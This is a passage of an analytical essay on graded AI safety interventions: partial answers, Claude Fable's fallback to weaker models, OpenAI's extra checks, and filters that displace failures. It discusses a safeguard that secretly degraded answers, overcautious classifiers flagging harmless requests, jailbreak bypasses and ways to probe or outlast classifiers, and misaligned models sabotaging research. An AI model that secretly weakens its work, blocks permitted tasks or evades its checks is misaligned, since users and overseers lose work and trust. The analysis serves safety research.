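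A flat refusal passes both tests, so neither measures how often the models gave partial answers. The GPT-6 Astra card, which measures helpfulness on legitimate requests separately, reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive, judgemental caveats. GPT-5.5's cybersecurity training was also meant to reduce "overly caveated responses".

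OpenAI also still judges users, and can make Astra refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from those it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI trained this ability into the model but can adjust it while the model is in use, so it is partly a runtime intervention. Two people can therefore ask the same question and receive answers with different amounts of detail.

Partial answers looked less reliable in an independent test. Uppaal and colleagues scored 20 models on utility, giving no credit for unsafe answers. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.56 out of 1, against an average of 0.42. Its average safety was close to that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, but GPT-5.4 more often gave safe answers to all three versions of a task.

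Small changes in wording often affected whether a model answered safely. When Uppaal and colleagues gave models five phrasings of the same ambiguous request, 53% of the sets produced only safe answers, 21% only unsafe ones, and 25% a mixture. Safe-completion training was supposed to reduce this kind of brittleness, which OpenAI had illustrated with o3 and the firework question. The percentages are averages across all the models, most of which come from other developers, so they do not measure how well OpenAI's method works.

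Partial answers that stayed safe kept most of their usefulness. When a model answered both the benign and the ambiguous version of a task safely, utility was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous version. This figure may understate the drop, because it excludes the tasks where models found it hardest to be both safe and useful.

### What users think of partial answers

The user study by Zheng and colleagues collected 3,840 ratings, eight from each of its 480 participants. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question, ranging from a direct refusal to a full answer. For each rating, participants read a question and an assigned motive, either benign or malicious, then scored one response on several seven-point scales. The averages below follow from the study's regression results.

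| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Redirection to a related topic | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Partial compliance did better than every kind of refusal on all four scales. This kind of partial answer leaves out information without notice, yet participants rated it at least as transparent as a refusal that gave reasons. They also thought it mostly complied, rating its compliance only 1.34 points below that of a full answer, compared with 4.18 points below for a direct refusal. Participants may therefore have preferred it partly because they did not notice what was missing.

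This weakens the study's support for safe completions. GPT-5's answer about fireworks begins with an apology and states what it will not provide, so it is closer to redirection, which scored 2.59 for helpfulness, than to partial compliance. To get the higher ratings of partial compliance, an operator might have to hide the omission.

People with harmful motives also liked partial answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that malicious motives made reactions to refusals more negative, but their regression includes more terms than the study's design can separate. When the terms are added together, partial compliance has an average helpfulness rating of about 4.1 with a benign motive and 3.8 with a malicious one. Satisfaction was almost identical for the two motives. If these ratings reflected real help, partial answers would be helping both groups almost equally.

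The study's findings probably do not reflect real use very well. The questions were mild, such as how vaccines work or which jokes have lasted, and the researchers screened every response to make sure it was harmless, so the study cannot show whether partial compliance prevents harm. All participants were in the United States. They saw only one response to each question, so they never found out whether a follow-up would reveal more or whether the vague answer would prove inadequate.

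Models rarely gave partial answers on their own. Zheng and colleagues classified how nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responded to the study's own 45 questions and 440 from another safety test. When the motive behind a question was malicious, partial compliance was the least common of the alternatives to a full answer.

They then used six reward models, which score answers during training, to rate the five kinds of response. One was GPT-4o acting as a judge. The reward models often rated partial compliance lowest among the alternatives to a full answer, and several ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious. Training with such scores would teach a model to avoid the responses that users liked best after full answers. OpenAI's reward for indirect help is one way to change this incentive.

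Newer models still seem to use partial compliance sparingly on harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models including Claude Opus 4.6 complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4%. Graded answers are already normal for ambiguous requests, which Uppaal and colleagues found that models almost never refused outright. About 22% of responses were high-level answers, 54% turned the request into a safer task, and 22% answered it directly.

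### Whether an outside editor could do as well

The user ratings could plausibly apply to runtime editing, because participants judged finished text. A rewriting system that produced the same text should receive about the same ratings. OpenAI's results are harder to apply, because its models selected what to leave out before they began to answer.

In the firework example, GPT-5 planned its answer in its chain of thought, first to omit the specific numbers and then to point to safety standards. It could then write every sentence to fit that plan. An outside editor starts with an answer already built around the numbers, and may lack the model's knowledge of the subject needed to find a useful replacement.

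Regenerating the whole answer with the policy in the prompt would come closer to safe completion, because the model could plan again. OpenAI created its supervised training examples in much this way, so a prompted model can write safe completions without new training, at least often enough for a filter to collect good ones. OpenAI's two comparisons did not include a model with only such a prompt, so they do not show how much of the benefit an operator could get at runtime. The operator would also pay for the longer prompt, and for a second answer whenever it discarded the first.

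However, planning does not guarantee a safe answer. Uppaal and colleagues took the ambiguous prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model whether each prompt called for an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal. In these cases, the model could identify the right approach but had not followed it when writing its original answer.

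A separate check on the text can catch some of those failures. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests and added a monitor that reads the model's output and blocks high-risk responses without trying to repair them. The model writes the partial answer, and the monitor intervenes only when that answer is too risky. This avoids the problem of editing a text that another system has planned.

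## Handing requests to a weaker model, and weakening answers in secret

Fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model, which writes an answer from scratch. The answer should be coherent, because it isn't an edited version of text that another model planned, but the user still gets less than a full answer. Anthropic has used fallback in Claude Fable since launching Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and has published figures on how often it happens and what it costs.

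### How Claude Fable falls back

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Fable adds guard classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). For cybersecurity, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language model classifier. The two outputs together determine whether the system stops Fable. Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage classifier works similarly, but it can only allow or refuse.

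According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Claude's apps rerun the blocked request on an Opus model, show a notice and label the new answer with that model's name. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back to Fable, which may trigger the classifier again because the flagged text is still in the conversation. The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can also cause a fallback.

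Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too.

Developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API) get a block by default. The API returns the reason for the refusal, and developers must opt in to have a weaker model answer instead. The same verdict therefore leads to a graded intervention in the app and, by default, a block in the API. The API sends the refusal with status code 200, which normally means that a request succeeded, so a program that checks only for error codes could mistake the refusal for an answer.

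### When a weaker model is safer

People who argue for fallback assume that the harm comes from abilities the weaker model lacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stated this assumption for Fable 5, saying that its fallback model, Opus 4.8, could not reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. In this case, the loss model's residual harm $g$ is the harm someone could do with Opus's answer, divided by the harm they could do with Fable's.

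Anthropic's cybersecurity tests allow a rough estimate of this fraction. They compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which shows what Fable's underlying model can do without safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus score as a fraction of Mythos score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% | 0.10 |
| Steps towards exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 0.51 |
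| Finding a new flaw and writing to memory through it | 32.4% | 18.2% | 0.56 |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 0.93 |

If these scores measured harm, fallback would remove about 90% of it in the first test and only 7% in the last. So even within cybersecurity, the assumption holds for only some tasks.

Handing requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would not have helped in a case that briefly made Fable 5 unavailable. Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the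 much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic used these results to argue that the bypass had exposed no dangerous ability.

A weaker model can also be easier to attack. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An attacker who triggers a fallback only has to get past the second model's defences, and that model's limited ability may be the main protection left. The whole system can still be safer than the weaker model alone. When Anthropic had an automated investigator try to misuse Fable 5 with its safeguards on, more than half of the conversations fell back to Opus, but Fable appeared less open to misuse overall than Opus 4.8 alone.

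Another problem is that the strong model may do part of a long task before a classifier fires. In the Chrome test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Opus could then continue from whatever Fable had produced. This seems to have helped little, as Fable with fallback scored almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. In a version that blocked flagged requests instead, Anthropic found that Fable made no progress. That version did not include attempts to evade the classifiers, and an attacker who tried this might delay the flag until most of the work was done.

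The fallback model also has to stay weaker than the model it replaces. On September 22, three weeks after Fable 5.1, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test reported, so the newest Opus model was no longer a safe substitute for Fable. Fable 5 and 5.1 now send flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for Opus 5.5. Each time the best model improves and the fallback model does not, the answers honest users get to flagged requests fall further behind those everyone else gets.

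Some harms do not depend on a model's ability in this way. For example, a rival could learn something from copying a weaker model too. Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning instead of falling back to a weaker model, although Fable does fall back when it detects distillation.

### Defenders and attackers with the same needs

Fallback works best when honest users need a less capable model than attackers do. Opus may be capable enough to help someone interpret a blood test, but it would not be enough for someone designing a virus. Falling back then leaves little residual harm and loses little usefulness.

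If both groups need the same thing, fallback has no such advantage. Suppose an attacker and a defender each need a working Firefox exploit, one to break into computers and the other to prove that a flaw is serious. Using the scores above, Opus would leave the attacker with 10% of Fable's help and take 90% of it away from the defender. More generally, if the weaker model retains a fraction $g$ of the value for everyone, lost usefulness is

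$$h = 1 - g$$

and $g + h = 1$. This is the line an operator can reach by blocking requests at random. For a perfectly dual-use task, fallback is no better than that, however large the gap between the two models.

Fallback therefore helps mostly with harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake or that need only modest ability. Separating defenders from attackers requires information about the user. Anthropic gives Mythos to organisations that pass its cybersecurity or life sciences verification, and *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the US government had to approve the first organisations to regain access.

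### What fallback costs honest users

In Anthropic's early data, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The share of requests affected could be quite different, because one session can contain many requests.

The best evidence on lost usefulness comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model performs by typing commands. Anthropic ran each task five times.

| Model | Score |
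|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the safeguards | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fable fell back in 20.9% of the runs and lost 3.7 points overall, or an average of about 18 points per fallback run. If those runs would otherwise have scored 88% like the rest, $h$ was about 0.2. Refusing in all of them would have reduced the overall score to about 70%, so on this test fallback preserved most of the value that blocking would have destroyed.

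But the loss was larger than expected from the gap between the two models. If fallbacks had happened at random and Opus had performed as usual, Fable should have scored about 86.9%. Fable fell back in only a fifth of the runs, yet lost about 70% of its lead over Opus. The classifiers may have flagged the tasks where Fable's extra ability mattered most, or Opus may have struggled to take over partway through. With only 445 runs per model, chance could also explain part of the difference.

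The loss in performance varies greatly from task to task. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses real software repairs, Fable scored 80.0% and Mythos 80.3%. On ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. The cybersecurity classifiers treat this as forbidden, so Anthropic did not report a separate score for Fable. The loss on Terminal-Bench persisted in the next version. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 because cybersecurity safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

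If a classifier stops Fable midway through an answer, users pay for the tokens it has already written and for the answer from Opus. Anthropic credits them for the extra cost of having Opus read the conversation again.

### The safety margin

Many false interventions are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. The margin makes it less likely that a classifier will miss a harmful request because of a slight misjudgment. It also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, and a weak one may only get answers to requests inside the margin, which would have done little harm anyway. Anthropic classifies the bypass that Amazon found as a weak jailbreak of this kind.

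A wide margin is easier to justify with fallback than with refusals. In the loss model, a system that can only allow or block should intervene once the odds that a request is harmful exceed $B/H$. The threshold for a graded response is $h/(1-g)$ times that. With $h = 0.2$ from Terminal-Bench and $g = 0.1$ from the Firefox test, the graded threshold is about 4.5 times lower. Because the two values come from different kinds of work, the calculation shows why the margin can widen but not how wide Anthropic's should be.

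Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch because a precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and it preferred to release the model's other abilities first. After the Amazon report, it trained a classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Opus 5.5 also launched with a temporarily wider margin.

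At launch, Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later consulted experts, rewrote the rules behind the classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly on everyday questions about health and education. By the company's later standard, most of the original biology fallbacks were false interventions. Fable 5 still falls back on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research or drug development.

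Fable 5.2 has the same structure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz also finds that only the safeguards differ.

### Two models under one name

Fallback makes a model's benchmark scores harder to interpret, because they may include answers from two models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. Professional testers could not easily tell whether they were measuring a Mythos-class model or a weaker one under the same name. Testers also disagreed on whether to credit Fable with Opus's answers.

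A model's scores can also change while its weights stay the same. When Fable 5 returned in July after the export controls, many users were convinced it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside testing firm found within a day that the weights were unchanged but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The same Fable 5 could therefore score differently in June, in July and after the August biology update.

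A company choosing a product needs the score with safeguards on, because that is what its staff will get. Someone estimating the danger of the underlying model needs the score with safeguards off, which only Anthropic and the organisations it trusts can measure. A tester can at least report how often requests fell back to the weaker model, as Anthropic did for Terminal-Bench, so that readers can see how much of the result came from each model.

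### OpenAI's pause for extra checks

OpenAI delays the answer instead of switching models as Anthropic does. When its systems flag a cybersecurity or biology request to some versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows a message and runs another automated check. If the answer passes, it continues in full; otherwise, OpenAI tells the user that the content cannot be shown.

This is a more careful decision between allowing and blocking, so by itself it is not a graded intervention. An honest user whose answer passes only has to wait longer. If the check is accurate, this works better than fallback, because a defender who needs the strongest model still gets it. But if the final check wrongly blocks an answer, the user gets nothing, whereas a user wrongly flagged by Anthropic's classifiers still gets an answer from a weaker model.

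OpenAI may also offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use the extra checks. The user chooses whether to switch, and the option apparently relies on the same assumption that a weaker model needs less protection. OpenAI promises not to switch models silently through this control. However, users decide without knowing whether the stronger model's answer would have passed the checks, so some will accept a weaker answer to avoid the wait.

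If someone sends many potentially risky requests, OpenAI may also temporarily check every request from that account to the two stronger versions of GPT-5.6. This slows repeated probing, but a security researcher may have to wait for answers to ordinary questions too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes an identity-based programme that reduces such friction for professionals who apply and are accepted. OpenAI wrote the rules on extra checks for GPT-5.6, so they may not apply to the GPT-6 models.

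### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback, but it disclosed another safeguard only in the model's 319-page system card. That safeguard limited Fable's help with developing frontier language models, for example with building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fortune (2026) noted that Fable's other restrictions redirected users openly, whereas Anthropic described this one as "not visible to the user".

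Fable itself still answered these requests, but with reduced abilities. The original text, which Mowshowitz quotes, listed three possible methods: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The last trains a small set of added or adjusted weights, which an operator can apply only to flagged requests.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the intervention could be common. The system would have altered roughly 30% of their requests if they each sent an average amount of traffic, and about 3% if they each sent ten times the average.

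The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reacted quickly, sharing a post on June 10 under the heading "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". The next day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for the refusal. It also revised the system card, which now describes only the new policy.

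The hidden safeguard did not use fallback, and the fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and distillation were visible from the start. Several secondary reports confused the two. Tech Jack Solutions wrote that Fable silently fell back to Opus 4.8 before June 11, and WinBuzzer (2026) called the hidden safeguard a defence against distillation. A silent fallback would have given users a weaker model's best answer, whereas the hidden safeguard gave them an answer from a strong model that Anthropic had deliberately impaired.

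There is little evidence of how well the hidden safeguard worked. The revised system card discusses it mainly in section 7.6, as a question of model welfare. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in Mythos 5. The launched version did not increase those signs compared with the model without the safeguard. The section does not report whether the reasoning failures disappeared, how much weaker the answers were or how often the safeguard altered innocent work. The prototypes show that reducing one ability inside a running model can unintentionally disrupt its reasoning, much as steering often changes behaviours it was not meant to affect.

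### The argument for secrecy

The case for hiding such a safeguard depends on four premises:

- Helping other developers build frontier models faster is harmful enough to restrict.
- A visible safeguard lets them find out by trial and error which requests get through.
- A safeguard that they cannot probe can cover fewer requests, so it disturbs fewer honest users.
- Honest users lose little when the system makes a mistake.

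Anthropic is concerned that rival developers might build equally dangerous systems without comparable protections, though it admitted that it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also argued that its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and that a technical restriction avoids helping those most willing to break the terms. This argument supports enforcing the rule with software, but not hiding the enforcement. The revised system card repeats it almost word for word in support of visible fallback.

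WinBuzzer's claim that visible safeguards may be easier to probe is stronger. When there is a notice, users learn after each attempt whether the classifier fired, so they can keep rewording a request until it doesn't. If the safeguard weakens the answer without saying so, they have to infer its presence from the answer's quality. If it lowered the success rate on a coding task from 80% to 60%, a tester would need about 80 attempts with each of two wordings to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

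That would deter a casual user, but it is a small expense for a company training frontier models, which probably already has staff who run such comparisons every day. Anthropic had also disclosed the policy in its system card, so its intended targets knew what to look for. The secrecy would therefore have worked better against individuals who could not afford to test for it than against the organisations it was aimed at.

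Operators can also make probing harder without deceiving anyone. Anthropic now charges for some refusals issued before any output, including those by the biology and frontier AI classifiers, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It keeps data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI's account-level checks slow down repeated attempts.

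The third premise follows from the second. If attackers can find where a visible classifier starts to intervene, the operator needs a wider safety margin, which means more false interventions. WinBuzzer reports this as a likely drawback of Anthropic's reversal. Later evidence suggests the drawback was modest, since as of September 2026 the visible safeguard on frontier AI development had one of the lowest false positive rates of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic has not published figures for the hidden version, so it may have been even more precise, or the visible one may be easier to evade.

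The weakest premise is that mistakes do little harm to honest users. Someone who sees a fallback notice can reword the request, ask another model or report an error. Anthropic asks for these reports to help it narrow its classifiers. Someone who receives a secretly weakened answer cannot report a false positive, because they do not know one occurred. The operator then has to find its mistakes without users' reports, and may conclude from the lack of complaints that the classifier is accurate.

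The user may also be worse off than with a refusal. An engineer could spend days debugging a training system that Fable had built badly on purpose. In the loss model, $h$ exceeds 1 in this case. A weak answer is especially costly in this field because training runs are expensive and the engineer may not discover the fault until one has failed.

Critics quoted by Fortune said that users couldn't trust such a tool, and that it should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. This objection applies even to people whose answers the system never weakened. Suppose a researcher gets a poor answer 10% of the time for ordinary reasons, and the safeguard secretly spoils another 1% of requests. The safeguard would cause only about 9% of the poor answers, but the researcher would have reason to suspect all of them.

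Researchers also objected that hidden weakening could corrupt their results. If a team used Fable to implement a new training method and the safeguard impaired the code, the team might wrongly conclude that the method did not work and publish that. An outside evaluator measuring Fable's ability to do AI research would get a score that was too low, which could lead others to underestimate an ability that Anthropic considered dangerous enough to restrict.

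A hidden safeguard could also make misaligned models harder to detect. Anthropic's risk assessment considers the possibility that a misaligned model would undermine research at other AI companies. Anthropic expects clumsy or inexplicable actions to help those companies notice. A hidden safeguard that makes a model worse at AI research would produce similar signs, so a company could dismiss real sabotage as Anthropic's policy or waste time investigating the policy as sabotage.

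Together, these objections outweigh the case for secrecy here. Secrecy's one clear advantage was that it made probing harder, and Anthropic and OpenAI can also do that openly. The reversal left the first premise unresolved, however. Willison welcomed the end of the hidden version but thought it would have been much better to drop the restriction on AI development altogether. Anthropic kept the restriction, and later gave Opus 5.5 a similar safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 5.

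## Failures that become harder to detect

The most serious argument against graded interventions is that they replace failures people can see with failures nobody notices. It has three steps:

- An intervention removes the outputs that its detector recognises.
- The model's tendency to fail remains, because a runtime intervention leaves the weights unchanged.
- The failures that survive are therefore the ones the detector misses.

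### Selection and displacement

This argument does not show that hidden failures become more common. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 80 are harmful in a way the detector recognises and 20 in a way it misses. The table shows which failures would reach users.

| Response to flagged answers | Recognisable failures | Hidden failures | Hidden share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 20% |
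| Block | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Graded, with every flagged answer made safe | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Graded, with a quarter of flagged answers still harmful but no longer recognisable | 0 | 40 | 100% |

The hidden share rises to 100% whether the system blocks or edits, because the detector has removed all the other failures. The number of hidden failures rises only in the last row, which has 20 displaced failures in addition to the 20 that were hidden from the start.

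Displacement is possible because a graded intervention puts a new answer in place of the flagged one, and the new answer can fail too. Let $v$ be the probability that an answer to a given prompt fails recognisably and $u$ the probability that it fails in a hidden way. If the system regenerates the answer until one passes the detector, the probability of a hidden failure becomes

$$\frac{u}{1-v}$$

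With $v = 0.08$ and $u = 0.02$, the probability rises only from 2% to 2.2%. On a prompt where the model almost always fails, with $v = 0.9$ and $u = 0.05$, the probability rises from 5% to 50%, whereas a block would leave it at 5%. Displacement should therefore be worst on the requests that most need an intervention.

Each step of the argument needs its own evidence. Researchers have to measure the detector's accuracy on text that the intervention has altered, since that text may be unlike the detector's training data. Unchanged weights don't prove that the model will fail again, because one different token can lead to a harmless answer. The experiments on editing chains of thought are better evidence of repeated failure, since models that had to rewrite a passage often expressed the same intention in other words. Researchers also have to count the failures that the detector misses, with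 and without the intervention, using a judge that doesn't miss the same kinds of failures.

A study without such a judge can easily give misleading results. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave several kinds of filter increasing numbers of attempts to find a safe answer. The rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. However, the filters relied partly on keywords, and a keyword rule also decided which answers counted as harmful. A harmful answer without those words would have passed both checks, so the study could not have found displaced failures.

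### Near-copies of memorised text

Copying offers a clearer test because researchers can compare an answer with the original text. Language models sometimes reproduce long passages from their training data, which can infringe copyright or reveal personal information. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes MemFree, a filter built to stop exact copying. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence that appears at least ten times in the training data. If so, the model must choose a different token.

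A passage can satisfy this rule if one token in every ten is changed, which leaves 90% of it intact. Some of the filtered text was similar, with misspellings, altered punctuation or "&" in place of "and". These are displaced failures in the strict sense, because the filter detected an exact copy and then passed a near-copy of the same passage.

MemFree usually avoided near-copies, and it greatly reduced similarity to the original when the model would otherwise have copied closely. Similarity rose by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only 0.16% of samples. Even without the filter, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorised passages when they included near-copies as when they counted only exact copies. Someone who began looking for near-copies only after installing the filter might wrongly blame it for all of them.

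Later work shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BloomScrub, which finds quotations from protected texts, has a model rewrite them, and checks again. The researchers compared it with MemFree on a model they had fine-tuned on news articles. In one collection, the longest stretch of text any answer shared with the original fell from 542 characters to 73 with MemFree and 54 with BloomScrub.

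The two methods look almost equally good by that measure, which is close to what both are designed to reduce. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many single-character edits would turn each answer into the original. MemFree increased this number only slightly, so most of the copied text was still there, while BloomScrub increased it more. MemFree's failures can also pass the detector and still be obvious to a reader, because the method leaves visible damage. In one answer, "forecasted" lost its ending, which left a stray space in "Bill is forecast to approach Bermuda".

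BloomScrub can also withhold an answer if rewriting fails. With this option on, no answer contained a quotation of more than 50 characters, and the average relevance rating fell from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5 on the same collection. Blocking was useful here as a last resort when the graded intervention failed. Zhang and colleagues note that copying a text's content in different words remains an open problem, so failures could still shift to that kind of copying.

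Another approach avoids searching for copied strings. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine a capable model that may have memorised protected books with a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the program keeps the KL divergence from the small model within a budget and otherwise stays as close as it can to the capable one. If $p_s$ is the small model's distribution and $p_r$ the capable model's, the result is

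$$q(t) \propto p_s(t)^{1-\beta}\,p_r(t)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and as large as the budget allows. The capable model becomes unusually certain of the next word when it recites a memorised passage, and the small model does not share that certainty. Reciting therefore uses up the budget quickly, and swapping an occasional word should not save much of it.

He and colleagues scored copying from 16 novels with six measures, four of them for near-copies. They treated the small model's score as the lowest achievable level of copying, since any fluent text shares some phrases with a book. Their method closed at least 75% of the gap between the two models for all six pairs of models they tried. MemFree did so for only one pair, and with less factual and less fluent text. The comparison may put MemFree at a disadvantage, because in these tests MemFree checked each answer against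 a single retrieved passage instead of the whole training set.

Even measures of near-copying miss some copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found passages that were clearly memorised but exceeded a five-edit limit for near-copies because of punctuation and formatting. Such small changes may not reduce the legal harm. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) suggests that the law might treat most near-verbatim text like verbatim text.

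Developers can also use training to weaken a model's tendency to copy. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open model, tested such a method on passages from old books. Overlap with the originals stayed at baseline under two ways of choosing tokens, including on a measure that allows gaps between matching words. If a model no longer tends to copy, there is little copying to shift into forms that are harder to detect.

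### Detoxification and minority groups

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested several methods for making the output of a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. One was a filter that generated up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. They evaluated the results with a different classifier, Perspective API, and with human raters.

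With the filter, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt would count as toxic fell from 44% to 5%. Human raters also found less toxicity. This is evidence against displacement, because the human ratings should not have fallen if insults had shifted into wording that the classifiers missed. The evidence is not conclusive. The researchers gave raters extra samples with high Perspective scores, and although they corrected the averages for this, the raters still saw relatively few of the low-scoring texts where displaced toxicity would be.

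The more serious problem was that, after strong detoxification, Perspective still rated some continuations as likely toxic, and people judged most of these harmless. For a model trained on heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further optimisation against Perspective might therefore have removed mentions of gay people without making the model less toxic.

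Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same kind of drawback with four methods, three of which act during generation. One of these, PPLM, adjusts a model's activations using a toxicity classifier. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another, GeDi, widened the gap between dialects as its strength increased. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

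All four methods reduced toxicity, but human raters found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when a prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels, because annotators often mistake that dialect for toxic language and much real abuse mentions minority groups. A classifier trained on those labels learns to associate the groups themselves with toxicity.

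An operator watching only average scores could easily miss this. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of texts, it cannot raise the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens by more than

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The unfiltered model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, was about 2.4. If a filter rejected 99 of every 100 texts about female actors, the loss on 100-token documents would rise by at most 0.046, even though the subject would have almost disappeared from the model's output.

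These findings don't fit the displacement argument exactly. The interventions worsened service for some groups, which the toxicity score did not measure, but they did not turn toxic answers into subtler toxic ones.

Later research confirms that toxicity scores miss some kinds of bias. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) found racially stereotyped answers to prompts in African-American English even when toxicity scores stayed low. The researchers had deliberately corrupted the models' training data, so the study does not show that detoxification causes such answers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) studies bias when prompts never name the dialect. It reports that this bias grows when a model compares texts in two dialects directly, so a test that presents one text at a time can understate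 it.

### Watermarks and refusals

Watermarking also alters which words a model chooses, but it has no detector for harm and no safety purpose, so any change in safety is a side effect. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested two watermarks on models with up to 27 billion parameters. The KGW watermark raises the logits of a changing set of "green" tokens. The Gumbel watermark leaves the probabilities unchanged but replaces the random numbers used to draw each token with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens.

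Both watermarks made models less truthful, but their effects on refusals differed from model to model.

| Model and watermark | Change in refusals of harmless prompts | Change in unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, KGW | +14.2% | Fewer |
| Phi-3-Mini, Gumbel | +43.5% | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B, KGW | −7.0% | +1.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, Gumbel | −9.1% | +3.9% |

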